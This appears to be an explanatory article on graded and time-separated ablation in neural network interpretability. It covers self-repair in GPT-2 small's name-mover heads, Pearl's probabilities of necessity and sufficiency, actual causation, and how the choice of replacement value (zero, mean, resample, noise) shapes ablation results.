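# Graded and time-separated ablation as a test of whether a neural network component is causally necessary

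## Components, ablation and the question

Ablation means switching off or replacing one internal part of a trained neural network and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. If the behaviour gets worse, researchers commonly infer that the part was causally necessary, which means roughly that the behaviour would not have occurred without it. Graded ablation does this at several strengths, from slightly weakening the part to removing it completely. Time-separated ablation does it at different points while the network processes a text, or at different stages of the network's training.

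Ablation is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) sorts the field's methods into observation, which leaves the network unchanged, and intervention, which alters the network or its input to see what follows. People use ablation to argue about causes because it is an intervention. Observation alone will not reveal that a part contributes nothing to a behaviour, since the part can still be active every time the behaviour occurs.

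### How a transformer picks the next word

The transformer is the network design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is also the main object of study in mechanistic interpretability, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A transformer language model predicts how a text continues. The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is then converted into a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

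Each layer has two halves. The first consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions in the text. A head computes a "value" vector at every position, assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, and takes the weighted sum of their values. It then multiplies that sum by its own matrix and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The second half, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately and contains the layer's neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the position's vector, applies a nonlinear function to it, and contributes the result to what the MLP adds back to that vector.

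The word "adds" is important. Heads and MLPs do not overwrite each other's results. They all read from one shared vector per position and add their output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this shared vector the residual stream and describe it as a running sum of the original token vector and everything that the layers have so far added:

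final vector = token vector + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much a single head adds to the logit of a single token.

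Normalisation slightly complicates this additive picture. The model shifts and rescales the shared vector to a standard size before each half-layer reads it, and again before computing the final scores. Barez and colleagues explain that, for a fixed input, the rescaling is close to multiplying every contribution by one common factor, so the contributions can still be treated as a sum. But the factor depends on the whole vector, so removing a large contribution changes the factor and therefore the weight of everything that remains.

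A component is any internal part of the network that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction in the space of possible vectors. Its activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input.

### Removing one part

A researcher ablates a component by running the network on an input, replacing the component's activation with a value that does not carry its normal information, and letting the rest of the computation continue. The weights do not change. The simplest replacement is zero, and a common alternative is the component's average activation over many inputs. The choice between them can change the result.

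Suppose a network has to choose between a right word and a wrong one. The usual measure is the logit margin, the logit of the right word minus the logit of the wrong one. Three components contribute to it directly, and the third pushes towards the wrong word:

2.0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 2.2

Under softmax, the ratio of the two words' probabilities is e raised to the power of the margin, so the right word is about nine times as probable as the wrong one. Now set the first component to zero:

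0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2

The right word is now only about 1.2 times as probable as the wrong one. The ablation removed 2.0 of the original margin of 2.2, or 91%. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), which studies a language model working on patients' notes, defines the "necessity" of a set of heads as this share. A value of 1 means the ablation removed the whole margin, and a value above 1 means the decision flipped.

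In the example, the network still preferred the right word after losing nine tenths of its preference for it, so a test that only counted right answers would have registered no change. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ran into this problem at both ends of the accuracy scale with GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model got 0.0% of a set of addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on a word-copying task, where its confidence could fall a long way before any answer changed. In both cases, the log-probability of the right answer could still change. This is a good reason to prefer continuous measures such as log-probability or the logit margin. For graded ablation, a continuous measure is close to a requirement, because a measure with two values cannot trace a gradual effect on a single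 input.

Even the mechanical step of silencing a head can go wrong. In GPT-2, the code joins the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix, which mixes them. To silence one head, the researcher must zero its slice before the multiplication. Huang audited an existing implementation that zeroed a slice of the same size afterwards, when every number in it already held contributions from all the heads. On the copying task, the two versions gave essentially unrelated per-head effects (a correlation of 0.057) and shared none of their five most important heads. The faulty version is easy to write and raises no error, so a claim that a head matters depends first on whether the code ablated that head.

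### Mary, John and the name-mover heads

Much of the evidence on ablation comes from one small task, indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested the model GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The model is tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, so it is feasible to test all 144 heads.

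The measure is the logit margin between the two names, "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 examples it averaged 3.56, a probability ratio of about 35 to 1, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. However, the margin does not include the rest of the vocabulary. The right name received a probability of only 49% on average, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model's accuracy on the task is about 80%, presumably because it counts an answer as right only if the name scores higher than every other token.

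Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. To isolate each head's direct effect, they replaced its activation on the original sentence with the one it produced on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, but only along routes to the logits that did not pass through another head. The margin dropped sharply for three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.

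At the last position in the sentence, these heads direct most of their attention to "Mary" (an average weight of 0.59), and they copy whatever name they attend to. In a separate check of the copying, each of the three placed the input name among the five top-scoring tokens in more than 95% of samples, against less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues therefore named them name-mover heads. Some heads in earlier layers detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use that signal to turn the name movers' attention away from "John". Two late heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the right name, as the −0.3 does in the example above. The full account covers 26 heads in seven groups. Researchers use the term circuit for a set of components like this, which they claim together produce a behaviour.

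When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%, although given the above, we would expect the ablation to ruin the model's performance.

A rerun by Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, supplies the numbers to set this beside the toy sum. Their sentences gave a somewhat smaller intact margin, 2.574. The direct contributions of the heads were:

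| Heads | Direct contribution to the margin |
|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.519 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.567 |
| 133 remaining heads | −0.773 |

These add up to 2.313, and the rest presumably comes from the MLPs and the token vectors, which the table omits. If the network behaved like the toy example, setting the name movers to zero would leave 2.574 − 2.519 = 0.055, but Gong and colleagues measured 2.290. Most of the expected drop did not occur because other heads compensated by changing their contributions within the same run, an effect known as self-repair.

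Two reasonable ways of measuring the same three heads disagree badly. Their direct contribution is 98% of the margin, but ablating them removes 11% of it. Depending on which number they had, a researcher might conclude that the name movers are indispensable or that they hardly matter.

### Who relies on the answer

This problem most affects researchers who search for circuits. Barez and colleagues describe one large branch of that work as searching for minimal sets of components that suffice to reproduce a behaviour. Researchers use ablation both to find such sets and to check them. When Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by ablating everything outside it, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin. But a head that does little until another head fails will look unimportant in any search that ablates heads one at a time.

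The question also matters for safety. A developer might try to remove a dangerous capability from a model by disabling the components that seem to carry it. If the model then fails a test of that capability, the capability may be gone, or it may only be weakened, with other components able to restore it. Barez and colleagues list concept erasure among the safety applications of interpretability, but they warn that finding a mechanism and confirming it causally does not by itself give reliable control over the behaviour.

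A large and growing number of papers credit some behaviour to particular heads. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) studies heads that appear to respond to the content or the abstract form of a reasoning problem. It ablates more and more of them, up to half of all the heads in the model, and compares the results with ablating equal numbers of random heads. It grades the number of heads but ablates each one fully. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) grades the strength instead, scaling the output of chosen heads from zero to three times normal in eight models. In four of them, the effect under study weakened by 12 to 23% with the heads off and rose 5 to 11% above normal with the heads amplified. In both versions of Llama, a model family from Meta, the effect dropped substantially at triple strength, a reversal that a test with the heads only on or off would have missed.

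### One number or many

A single full-strength ablation yields one number: how far the behaviour fell. To get more, a researcher can vary the ablation strength, written α, which runs from 0 (the component's normal activation) to 1 (the replacement value):

activation used = (1 − α) × normal value + α × replacement value

A plot of the behaviour against the ablation strength α is a dose curve. In the toy example the margin is 2.2 − 2.0α, so the curve is a straight line from 2.2 to 0.2, and the intermediate strengths add no information beyond the two endpoints. They become informative only when the network departs from simple addition, for example because other components compensate or because a later component responds only once its input crosses a threshold. Real networks do depart from simple addition, as the name movers show. It is less obvious that the shape of the curve can reveal whether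 a component is necessary when the endpoint cannot.

Varying when a component is ablated raises a similar doubt. A component might matter only while the model processes the second "John" and have no effect by the end of the sentence. Ablating it throughout would not show when it mattered. Over the longer timescale of training, a network that loses a component and then trains further may recover the behaviour by other means. That could indicate that the component was never necessary, or only that the network learned to do without it.

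Testing at several strengths comes from pharmacology, where researchers give a drug at a range of doses and plot the response. Testing at several times comes from neuroscience, where researchers compare silencing a brain area briefly with destroying it permanently. Both practices are new in neural network research, and most of the graded experiments appear in 2026 preprints (papers posted before peer review).

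## What it means for a component to be necessary

When a paper calls a component necessary, it may be making any of four claims, and they differ greatly in strength:

- Ablating the component lowers the network's average score on the task.
- On this particular input, the network would have failed without the component.
- No working version of this network lacks the component, however anyone retrains or edits it.
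- No network of any design could do the task without such a component.

Most published definitions concern the average score but differ on how far it must fall. Barez and colleagues call a circuit causally necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, with no minimum drop. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which studies grammatical agreement, requires the model's preference for the correct form to drop almost to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) subtracts the accuracy lost by ablating a control set of components from the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit, and treats a positive remainder as evidence of necessity. *Criterion I1 — Necessity*, a web page of standards for interpretability claims, requires a drop under at least two ablation methods. A component whose ablation lowers accuracy by three points could therefore meet Barez and colleagues'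 definition but not the one used in the syntactic circuit study.

Ablation can test the claims about the average score and the single input, because both concern what one trained network does without one component. It can refute the two broader claims but cannot confirm them. If the network still does the task after the ablation, it is itself a working version without the component. If it fails, a retrained version or a different design might still succeed. Ruling that out would take a mathematical proof or, failing that, a long record of unsuccessful attempts to restore the behaviour.

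### Intervening and observing

The usual notation for an ablation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. If h is a component's normal activation and h' is the replacement value, then do(h := h') means the researcher sets the activation to h' and lets the rest of the computation run. The expression P(y | do(h := h')) is the probability of output y under that intervention.

This differs from P(y | h = h'), the probability of y among ordinary runs in which the activation happened to equal h'. If a head is inactive whenever a sentence contains no names, runs in which it is inactive will rarely end in the right name, even if the head contributes nothing. Forcing the head to be inactive on sentences that do contain names removes the activation's dependence on the input.

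Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the ladder to interpretability. A change in the average score is a result about interventions. The claim about a single input x₀ is a counterfactual, which they write as

y with h set to 0, on input x₀ ≠ y on input x₀

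Some researchers argue that most ablation and patching experiments do not support counterfactual claims, because such claims require a model of how every variable would have responded and a statement of what stays fixed.

Half of this objection seems too strong for a frozen network, because a researcher can run the same input twice from the same starting point, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats a neural network as a deterministic causal model, in which every activation is a known function of the others and a researcher can set any of them exactly. Unless the output involves random sampling, the input determines everything that happens, so rerunning it with the component ablated shows what would have happened on that input. The other half of the objection holds, because the researcher has to choose what to hold fixed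 during the rerun, and different choices can give opposite answers.

### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, turn the claim about single inputs into a number. Their probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that an effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur:

PN = P(y would be false if x were false | x and y are both true)

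PN is the share of the intact network's successes that become failures when the component is ablated. Suppose a network gets 160 of 200 inputs right. After the ablation, it fails on 40 of those 160, so PN is 40/160, or 0.25. It also gets 10 inputs right that it previously got wrong, but these don't affect PN.

| | Right after ablation | Wrong after ablation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when intact | 120 | 40 | 160 |
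| Wrong when intact | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Ablating the component lowers accuracy from 80% to 65%. The component was necessary for 40 of the 160 successes, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 25%. The relative fall in accuracy is smaller, 15/80 or 18.75%, because the model also gets 10 inputs right that it got wrong before ablation, which offsets 10 of the 40 losses.

The 25% cannot be calculated from the two accuracies alone. Successes fell from 160 to 130, so at least 30 successes became failures. At most 70 did, because there are only 70 failures after the ablation. PN could therefore be anywhere from 18.75% (30/160) to 43.75% (70/160), which is the range given by Tian and Pearl's general formula. The lower end is exact only if the ablation never corrects a wrong answer, an assumption they call monotonicity. This assumption is risky for neural networks. For example,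 GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the right name's score, and ablating them could easily turn a wrong answer into a right one. Calculating PN requires comparing the answers before and after ablation for each input.

Even without that comparison, if an ablation more than halves a network's accuracy, more than half of the network's successes depended on the component. The same arithmetic applies to disease. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held an exposure legally responsible for a disease if it more than doubles the risk, since it then probably caused any given case.

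Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, which here is the share of the ablated network's failures that restoring the component would correct. In the example it is 40/70, or 57%. The component was therefore necessary for a quarter of the successes and, with the rest of the network in place, sufficient to correct more than half of the ablated network's failures.

These probabilities require an outcome that either happens or does not, and whether a component is necessary can depend on which outcome is chosen. In the earlier example of three contributions to a logit margin, ablating the largest cut the margin from 2.2 to 0.2. That component was necessary for a margin above 1 but not for a margin above 0, which is enough to rank the right word above the wrong one.

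### AND gates and OR gates

The difference between necessity and sufficiency shows in a circuit with two parts, A and B, each either on (1) or off (0). An AND gate outputs 1 only if both parts are on, so each part is necessary for that output but not sufficient. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one part is on, so each part is sufficient but not necessary.

| | Both on, switch A off | Both on, switch both off | Both off, switch A on |
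|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR gate | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

In the AND gate, each part is necessary but not sufficient. Either part of the OR gate is sufficient, so neither is necessary alone. The OR gate's two parts are jointly necessary, however, because switching both off turns the output off.

Researchers run the same tests on real networks by activation patching, copying a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. To noise a component, they run the original prompt and insert the activation from an altered prompt, then measure how much of the behaviour disappears. To denoise it, they run the altered prompt and insert the original activation, then measure how much returns. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) treat noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency. Part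 A of the AND gate would score 1 for noising and 0 for denoising, while part A of the OR gate would score 0 for noising and 1 for denoising. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs the OR pattern in a simplified model, with pairs of inputs on which patching any single component is sufficient but ablating any single component does not break the behaviour.

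Joshi and colleagues describe a common mistake under the heading "Sufficient ≠ Necessary". A researcher patches a set of components S, sees the average output change, and calls S "the mechanism". The experiment shows only that intervening on S is enough to shift the output. Another set might have shifted it equally well, and the behaviour might have survived without S, so S may be neither unique nor necessary. As an improvement, Joshi and colleagues endorse testing in both the noising and the denoising direction.

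Testing A for both sufficiency and necessity would help, and the results would correctly show that A is sufficient and unnecessary, but they would not identify B, the other half of the OR gate, as the reason. Real networks do contain this kind of redundancy. To detect it, the researcher has to ablate A and B together, which means knowing or guessing which components belong together. Even the attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

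### What to hold fixed

Under the but-for test, which the law applies to single cases, one event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. The OR gate is a problem for this test as a definition of cause. With both parts on, the output would have been 1 without A and also without B, so by this test neither part caused it, although nothing else in the circuit could have. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the standard usage of the term, which covers causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because ablating one component at a time is a but-for test and will systematically miss such causes.

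The best-known reply comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who kept the but-for test but allowed it to run with other variables held fixed. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simplified version. An event, or a group of events, X is an actual cause of an effect if three conditions hold:

- X and the effect both happened.
- If some set of other variables (possibly empty) had stayed at the values they actually took, changing X would have prevented the effect.
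- No smaller part of X meets the other two conditions.

In Halpern's main example, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would otherwise have done so. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, because the bottle would have shattered without it. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If that fact stays fixed, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because the bottle shatters without it whichever actual facts stay fixed.

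In the OR gate, by contrast, B was on, and holding it on keeps the output at 1 whatever happens to A, so A is not a cause by itself. The pair is a cause, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause". Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition did count A as a cause by itself, because it allowed A to be tested with B set to 0, a value B never took.

The two examples call for different experiments on a network. If a backup component is inactive until the main one fails, as Billy's rock was, the researcher can hold the backup at its normal value while ablating the main component. If both components are active all along, holding one at its normal value just preserves the behaviour, so the researcher has to ablate both.

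Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the first approach to the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. With the rest of the network free to respond, the name movers had an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74, so the backups looked more important. When they also held varying sets of later heads at their normal values, the average effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

The same choice explains why the two figures for the name movers conflict in the rerun by Gong and colleagues. The direct contribution assumes that every other head behaves as usual, while the ablation lets the other heads react. The name movers did cause the margin in the intact run, but most of it would have remained without them. That it would have remained matters more to a developer who wants to disable a capability, because the backup heads will be free to react when people use the model.

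Necessity does not always pass along a chain. Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking, but the hiker's survival did not depend on the boulder, because without it there would have been no danger. Similarly, in a network, component A can be necessary for component B's activation, and B for the answer, although A is not necessary for the answer.

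Mueller studied how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. An earlier search for components that affected the final answer had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as the outcome and found a chain from features that detect particular numbers, through features that detect lists of numbers, to features that detect increasing sequences. A claim of necessity is therefore incomplete unless it includes the outcome, because a component can be necessary for one outcome and appear irrelevant to a later one.

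### From a broken behaviour to a necessary component

Suppose an ablation does break the behaviour. The conclusion that the component was necessary needs several further premises, each open to an objection.

1. *The measure fell because the behaviour got worse.* A measure can fall for other reasons. The margin between "Mary" and "John" shrinks if the score for "John" rises, even if "Mary" remains the most probable word in the whole vocabulary.
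2. *The ablation removed the component's normal information and did nothing else.* The replacement value may be one that later components never normally receive, and they may malfunction as a result.
3. *The behaviour depended on this component in particular.* Removing any set of components reduces the network's capacity, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out, so ablating random components might have done similar harm.
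4. *The rest of the network responded in the way the claim assumes.* If the claim is about the component's own contribution, reactions elsewhere contaminate the result. If it is about whether the network can manage without the component, those reactions belong in the result, and holding them fixed would be the mistake.
5. *The tested inputs represent the inputs that the claim covers.* A component may be indispensable for one sentence template and irrelevant to another. Even within the 200 inputs of the worked example, 75% of the successes did not need it.
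6. *If this network fails without the component, every alternative would fail too.* Only the two broadest claims need this premise. No ablation of a single frozen network can support it, because further training might restore the behaviour.

If the first five premises hold, the component is necessary in a limited but useful sense, which applies only to this network and to the stated replacement value, inputs and measure. The second and third premises seem the most dangerous to leave unchecked, because if either fails, ablating a component that carries nothing relevant to the task can still cause a large drop. Backup components usually cause the opposite error by hiding the effect of a component that matters, so a missing drop needs different checks from a large one.

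### How often papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that interpretability researchers seldom state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experiment's result to support a causal claim. For activation patching, they list three: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, patching does not activate dormant parallel pathways, and the measure reflects the property of interest. Economists routinely state such assumptions, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same.

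They first audited ten papers, which one person coded. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have falsified its causal claim. Eight fully or partly presented a validation measure, such as the size of an ablation effect, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions it relied on.

In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. Again, no paper had a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 used a validation measure in place of the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders agreed modestly on that question, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

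The larger audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and one would not expect an abstract to contain a section of assumptions. The ten-paper audit used the main texts, but Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and do not claim they represent the field. Lin and Liu are also too hard on Wang and colleagues, who they say never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by ablating the name movers, even if they never stated a formal assumption about those heads.

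Joshi and colleagues examined the same problem in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. They compared verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" with the experiments behind them, and judged that about half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings, which is a fair reading because the study examined how people described their results and did not rerun any experiments.

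### Ablation as a three-variable model

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model accurately summarises a complicated one. Geiger and colleagues use it to state precisely what we claim about a network when we ablate a component. Their simple model has three variables: the input x, a switch z that is 1 if the component is ablated and 0 otherwise, and the output y. Arrows run from x and z to y, a structure called a collider.

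- If z = 1 and x is an input that should suffer, y is a degraded output chosen in advance.
- In every other case, y is the network's normal output.

For example, a researcher who thinks that some activations carry the concept "dog" would predict that ablating them makes the captions wrong for pictures of dogs and leaves all other captions unchanged. The three-variable model is an accurate summary only if the ablated network behaves exactly this way. This test is more demanding than checking for a fall in the average score, because the researcher has to say beforehand which inputs will fail and how. If the ablation also damaged the captions for cats, that would count against the hypothesis.

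The model also shows a limitation of ablation, since none of its variables stands for the concept itself or for the values it can take. As Geiger and colleagues point out, ablation studies try to determine whether a network uses a concept but do not describe how. The switch z also has only two positions. Describing a graded ablation would require replacing z with the ablation strength α and predicting an output for every value between 0 and 1.

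### Being part of the mechanism

Researchers sometimes say "necessary" when they mean that a component is part of the mechanism that produces a behaviour. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver called this relation constitutive relevance. Under his test, mutual manipulability, a part is relevant to a system's behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and making the system produce the behaviour changes the part. Neuroscientists test the first condition by damaging or stimulating a brain area, and the second by giving someone a task and recording how the area's activity changes.

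The name movers plausibly meet both conditions, because intervening on them can change the margin, and giving the model a sentence with two names changes what they attend to.

A component can be relevant to a task without being necessary for it. Part A of the OR gate is never necessary while B is on, but it belongs to the mechanism because switching it on when both parts are off turns the output on. Necessity does not imply relevance either, since a person needs a beating heart to do mental arithmetic, but the heart is not part of how they do it. Similarly, a network could contain a component that produces the same vector on every input and keeps later activations at a workable size. Ablating it might ruin every task, even though its activation does not depend on which task the network is doing.

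Craver's test is harder to apply to networks than this suggests. The only way to make a language model do a task is to give it a suitable input, and a new input changes the activations of many components, including ones with no role in the task. The half of the test that starts from the whole system therefore rules out little besides constant components like the one above, so the test depends mostly on ablation and other direct interventions.

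## What is put in the component's place

Later layers still read a value from an ablated component, so the researcher has to choose what that value is. This choice can affect the result more than the component does. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. An attention neuron is one of the numbers a head computes before multiplying by its output matrix. The intact model's top guess for the next token was right 60% of the time.

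| Replacement value for half the neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each neuron's most common value | 51.3% |
| Each neuron's average | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Values from randomly generated text | 17.9 to 27.0% |

The neurons are the same in every row. One set of replacement values lowered performance by only nine points, so losing these neurons need not lower it by more than that. A different set lowered it by a further 33 points.

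### Lost information and strange inputs

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information about the current input that the activation carried to later layers. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement value itself. That value may resemble the activation for some other input, so that the network responds as if it had received that input. Or it may conflict with the other components' outputs, giving later layers a combination that never occurred in training, so nothing guarantees that they respond to it sensibly.

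An ablation score adds the two parts together, which is the main confound in using ablation to test necessity. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5, 6 or 7, equally often, and the network's output equals that activation. Damage is measured as the squared difference between the intact and ablated outputs.

| Replacement value | Damage when the neuron would be 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
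| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 36.67 |

Both replacement values are constants, so both ablations delete all the information the neuron carried about the current input. The extra 36 comes entirely from choosing 0. A researcher who tried only 0 would judge the neuron 55 times as important as one who tried 6.

In a real network the harm is harder to predict, because later components respond nonlinearly. If the ablated neuron's output never fell below 3 during training, a later neuron that switches on only when that output is below 3 would never have switched on in training, but under zero ablation it switches on for every input.

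### Zero and mean ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's normal activation h with h' = 0. It tests whether the network still works when the component adds nothing to the residual stream. It needs no data and is easy to describe, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that zero is an arbitrary value, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. How arbitrary it is depends on the component. Pochinkov and colleagues plotted the activations of attention neurons in RoBERTa, an older language model, and found that most neurons' activations are spread symmetrically around zero. A minority are not, and one example has two peaks, neither at zero.

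Mean ablation sets h' to the average of h over a set of reference inputs. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, explain the difference by splitting the activation on input x into two terms:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the component's average output and δ(x) is the deviation from it on input x. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). For the constant component described earlier, which keeps later activations at a workable size, δ(x) is always 0, so mean ablation has no effect, while zero ablation might ruin performance on every task. Both results are correct, because the network needs the component's output, but that output carries no information about the input.

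Mean ablation depends on the reference inputs. If they all share a sentence template, the average preserves whatever the template contributes. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with unrelated names, to keep the grammar but remove the identity of the correct name. The average can also be a value that the component never produces. For example, a neuron whose output is always near 5 or near 7 can average 6, which later layers would never normally receive from it.

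Pochinkov and colleagues proposed using the most common value instead. This worked best in Mistral 7B, but not in every model. When 90% of RoBERTa's attention neurons were ablated, accuracy was 11.2% with zero ablation and 6.4% with the most common value. In an image model with half the neurons ablated, the differences between the three constants were not statistically significant.

### A pilot with reasoning heads

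Park and colleagues had to choose between zero and mean ablation when they studied models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They compared "reasoning heads", which appeared in a model's circuits only after that training, with heads that appeared only in the original model's circuits. In a pilot on a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they mean-ablated five heads of each kind and tested the model on American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) problems. The score fell from about 60 to about 50 whichever kind they ablated.

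They concluded that mean ablation did not discriminate well, because mathematical prompts vary so much in length and content that no good reference average exists. They switched to zero ablation for the main experiments, usually ablating five to ten heads. The table adds a third set, taken from a circuit for trivia questions. AIME is a harder mathematics competition, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

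| Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| Original model's heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| Trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Zeroing the different sets of heads did have different effects, but these did not clearly show that the reasoning heads mattered more. The original model's heads mattered more on two of the four tests. In the 7B version of the model, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3. A loss of trivia does not easily explain the total collapse after zeroing the trivia heads. Those heads may do something every task needs, or the zeros may have stopped the later layers from working properly.

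Preferring a method because it separates two groups of components is also risky. Equal drops under mean ablation might have been correct, and zero ablation can create a difference simply because one group's normal activations lie further from zero. Park and colleagues describe zero ablation as deliberately aggressive and treat a large drop only as evidence of necessity under complete removal.

### Activations from another input

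Resample ablation sets h' = h(x'), where x' is another input drawn at random. It tests whether the behaviour survives when the component's activation comes from a different input. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), reports the usual argument for taking values from other inputs, which is that this only uses values the component would really produce.

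Resampling does not prevent spoofing, because every value it inserts is normal but most are wrong for the current input. In the example with 5, 6 and 7, it gives an average damage of 1.33, twice that of the constant 6. A name-mover head resampled from a sentence about Alice would raise the score for "Alice" even when the current sentence is about someone else. The measured damage then includes the effect of the false information as well as the loss of the true information.

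Counterfactual ablation, the noising experiment described earlier, reduces the problem by choosing x' to match x in everything except the information under test, such as the names in a sentence. It tests only whether the behaviour depends on what differs between the two inputs, so it cannot detect a contribution that both inputs share. Matched inputs are also hard to write, and for many behaviours nobody knows how to write them. Mueller and colleagues add that the choice of x' partly defines the task. If x' replaces a name with a random one, the model has to prefer the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

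Some published findings depend on which of these values the researcher uses. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one group of inputs works better on that group than on others. It did in every model tested under resample ablation (p ≤ 0.028). The advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation (p from 0.09 to 0.21), and it disappeared under zero ablation, reversing in two models. The paper attributes the advantage under resample ablation to the resampled activations. This is plausible, but zero ablation nearly destroyed the circuits in the larger models, which left little room for any advantage to show.

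Other findings depend less on the choice of replacement value. Gong and colleagues ranked heads in GPT-2 small by how much more they mattered once the name movers were removed. The ranking was stable whether the replacement was zero, the mean, resampled values, or random values with the same mean and spread as the head's own.

### Added noise

A researcher can also leave the activation in place and add random noise:

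h' = h + noise

Adding noise to the activation tests how sensitive the behaviour is to disturbance at that point. It is a weak test of necessity because the original activation is still in the sum. Noise can therefore do more damage than a constant while removing less information. If the neuron in the example receives noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average damage is 1, compared with 0.67 from the constant 6, but a high reading is still more likely to have started as a 7 than as a 5.

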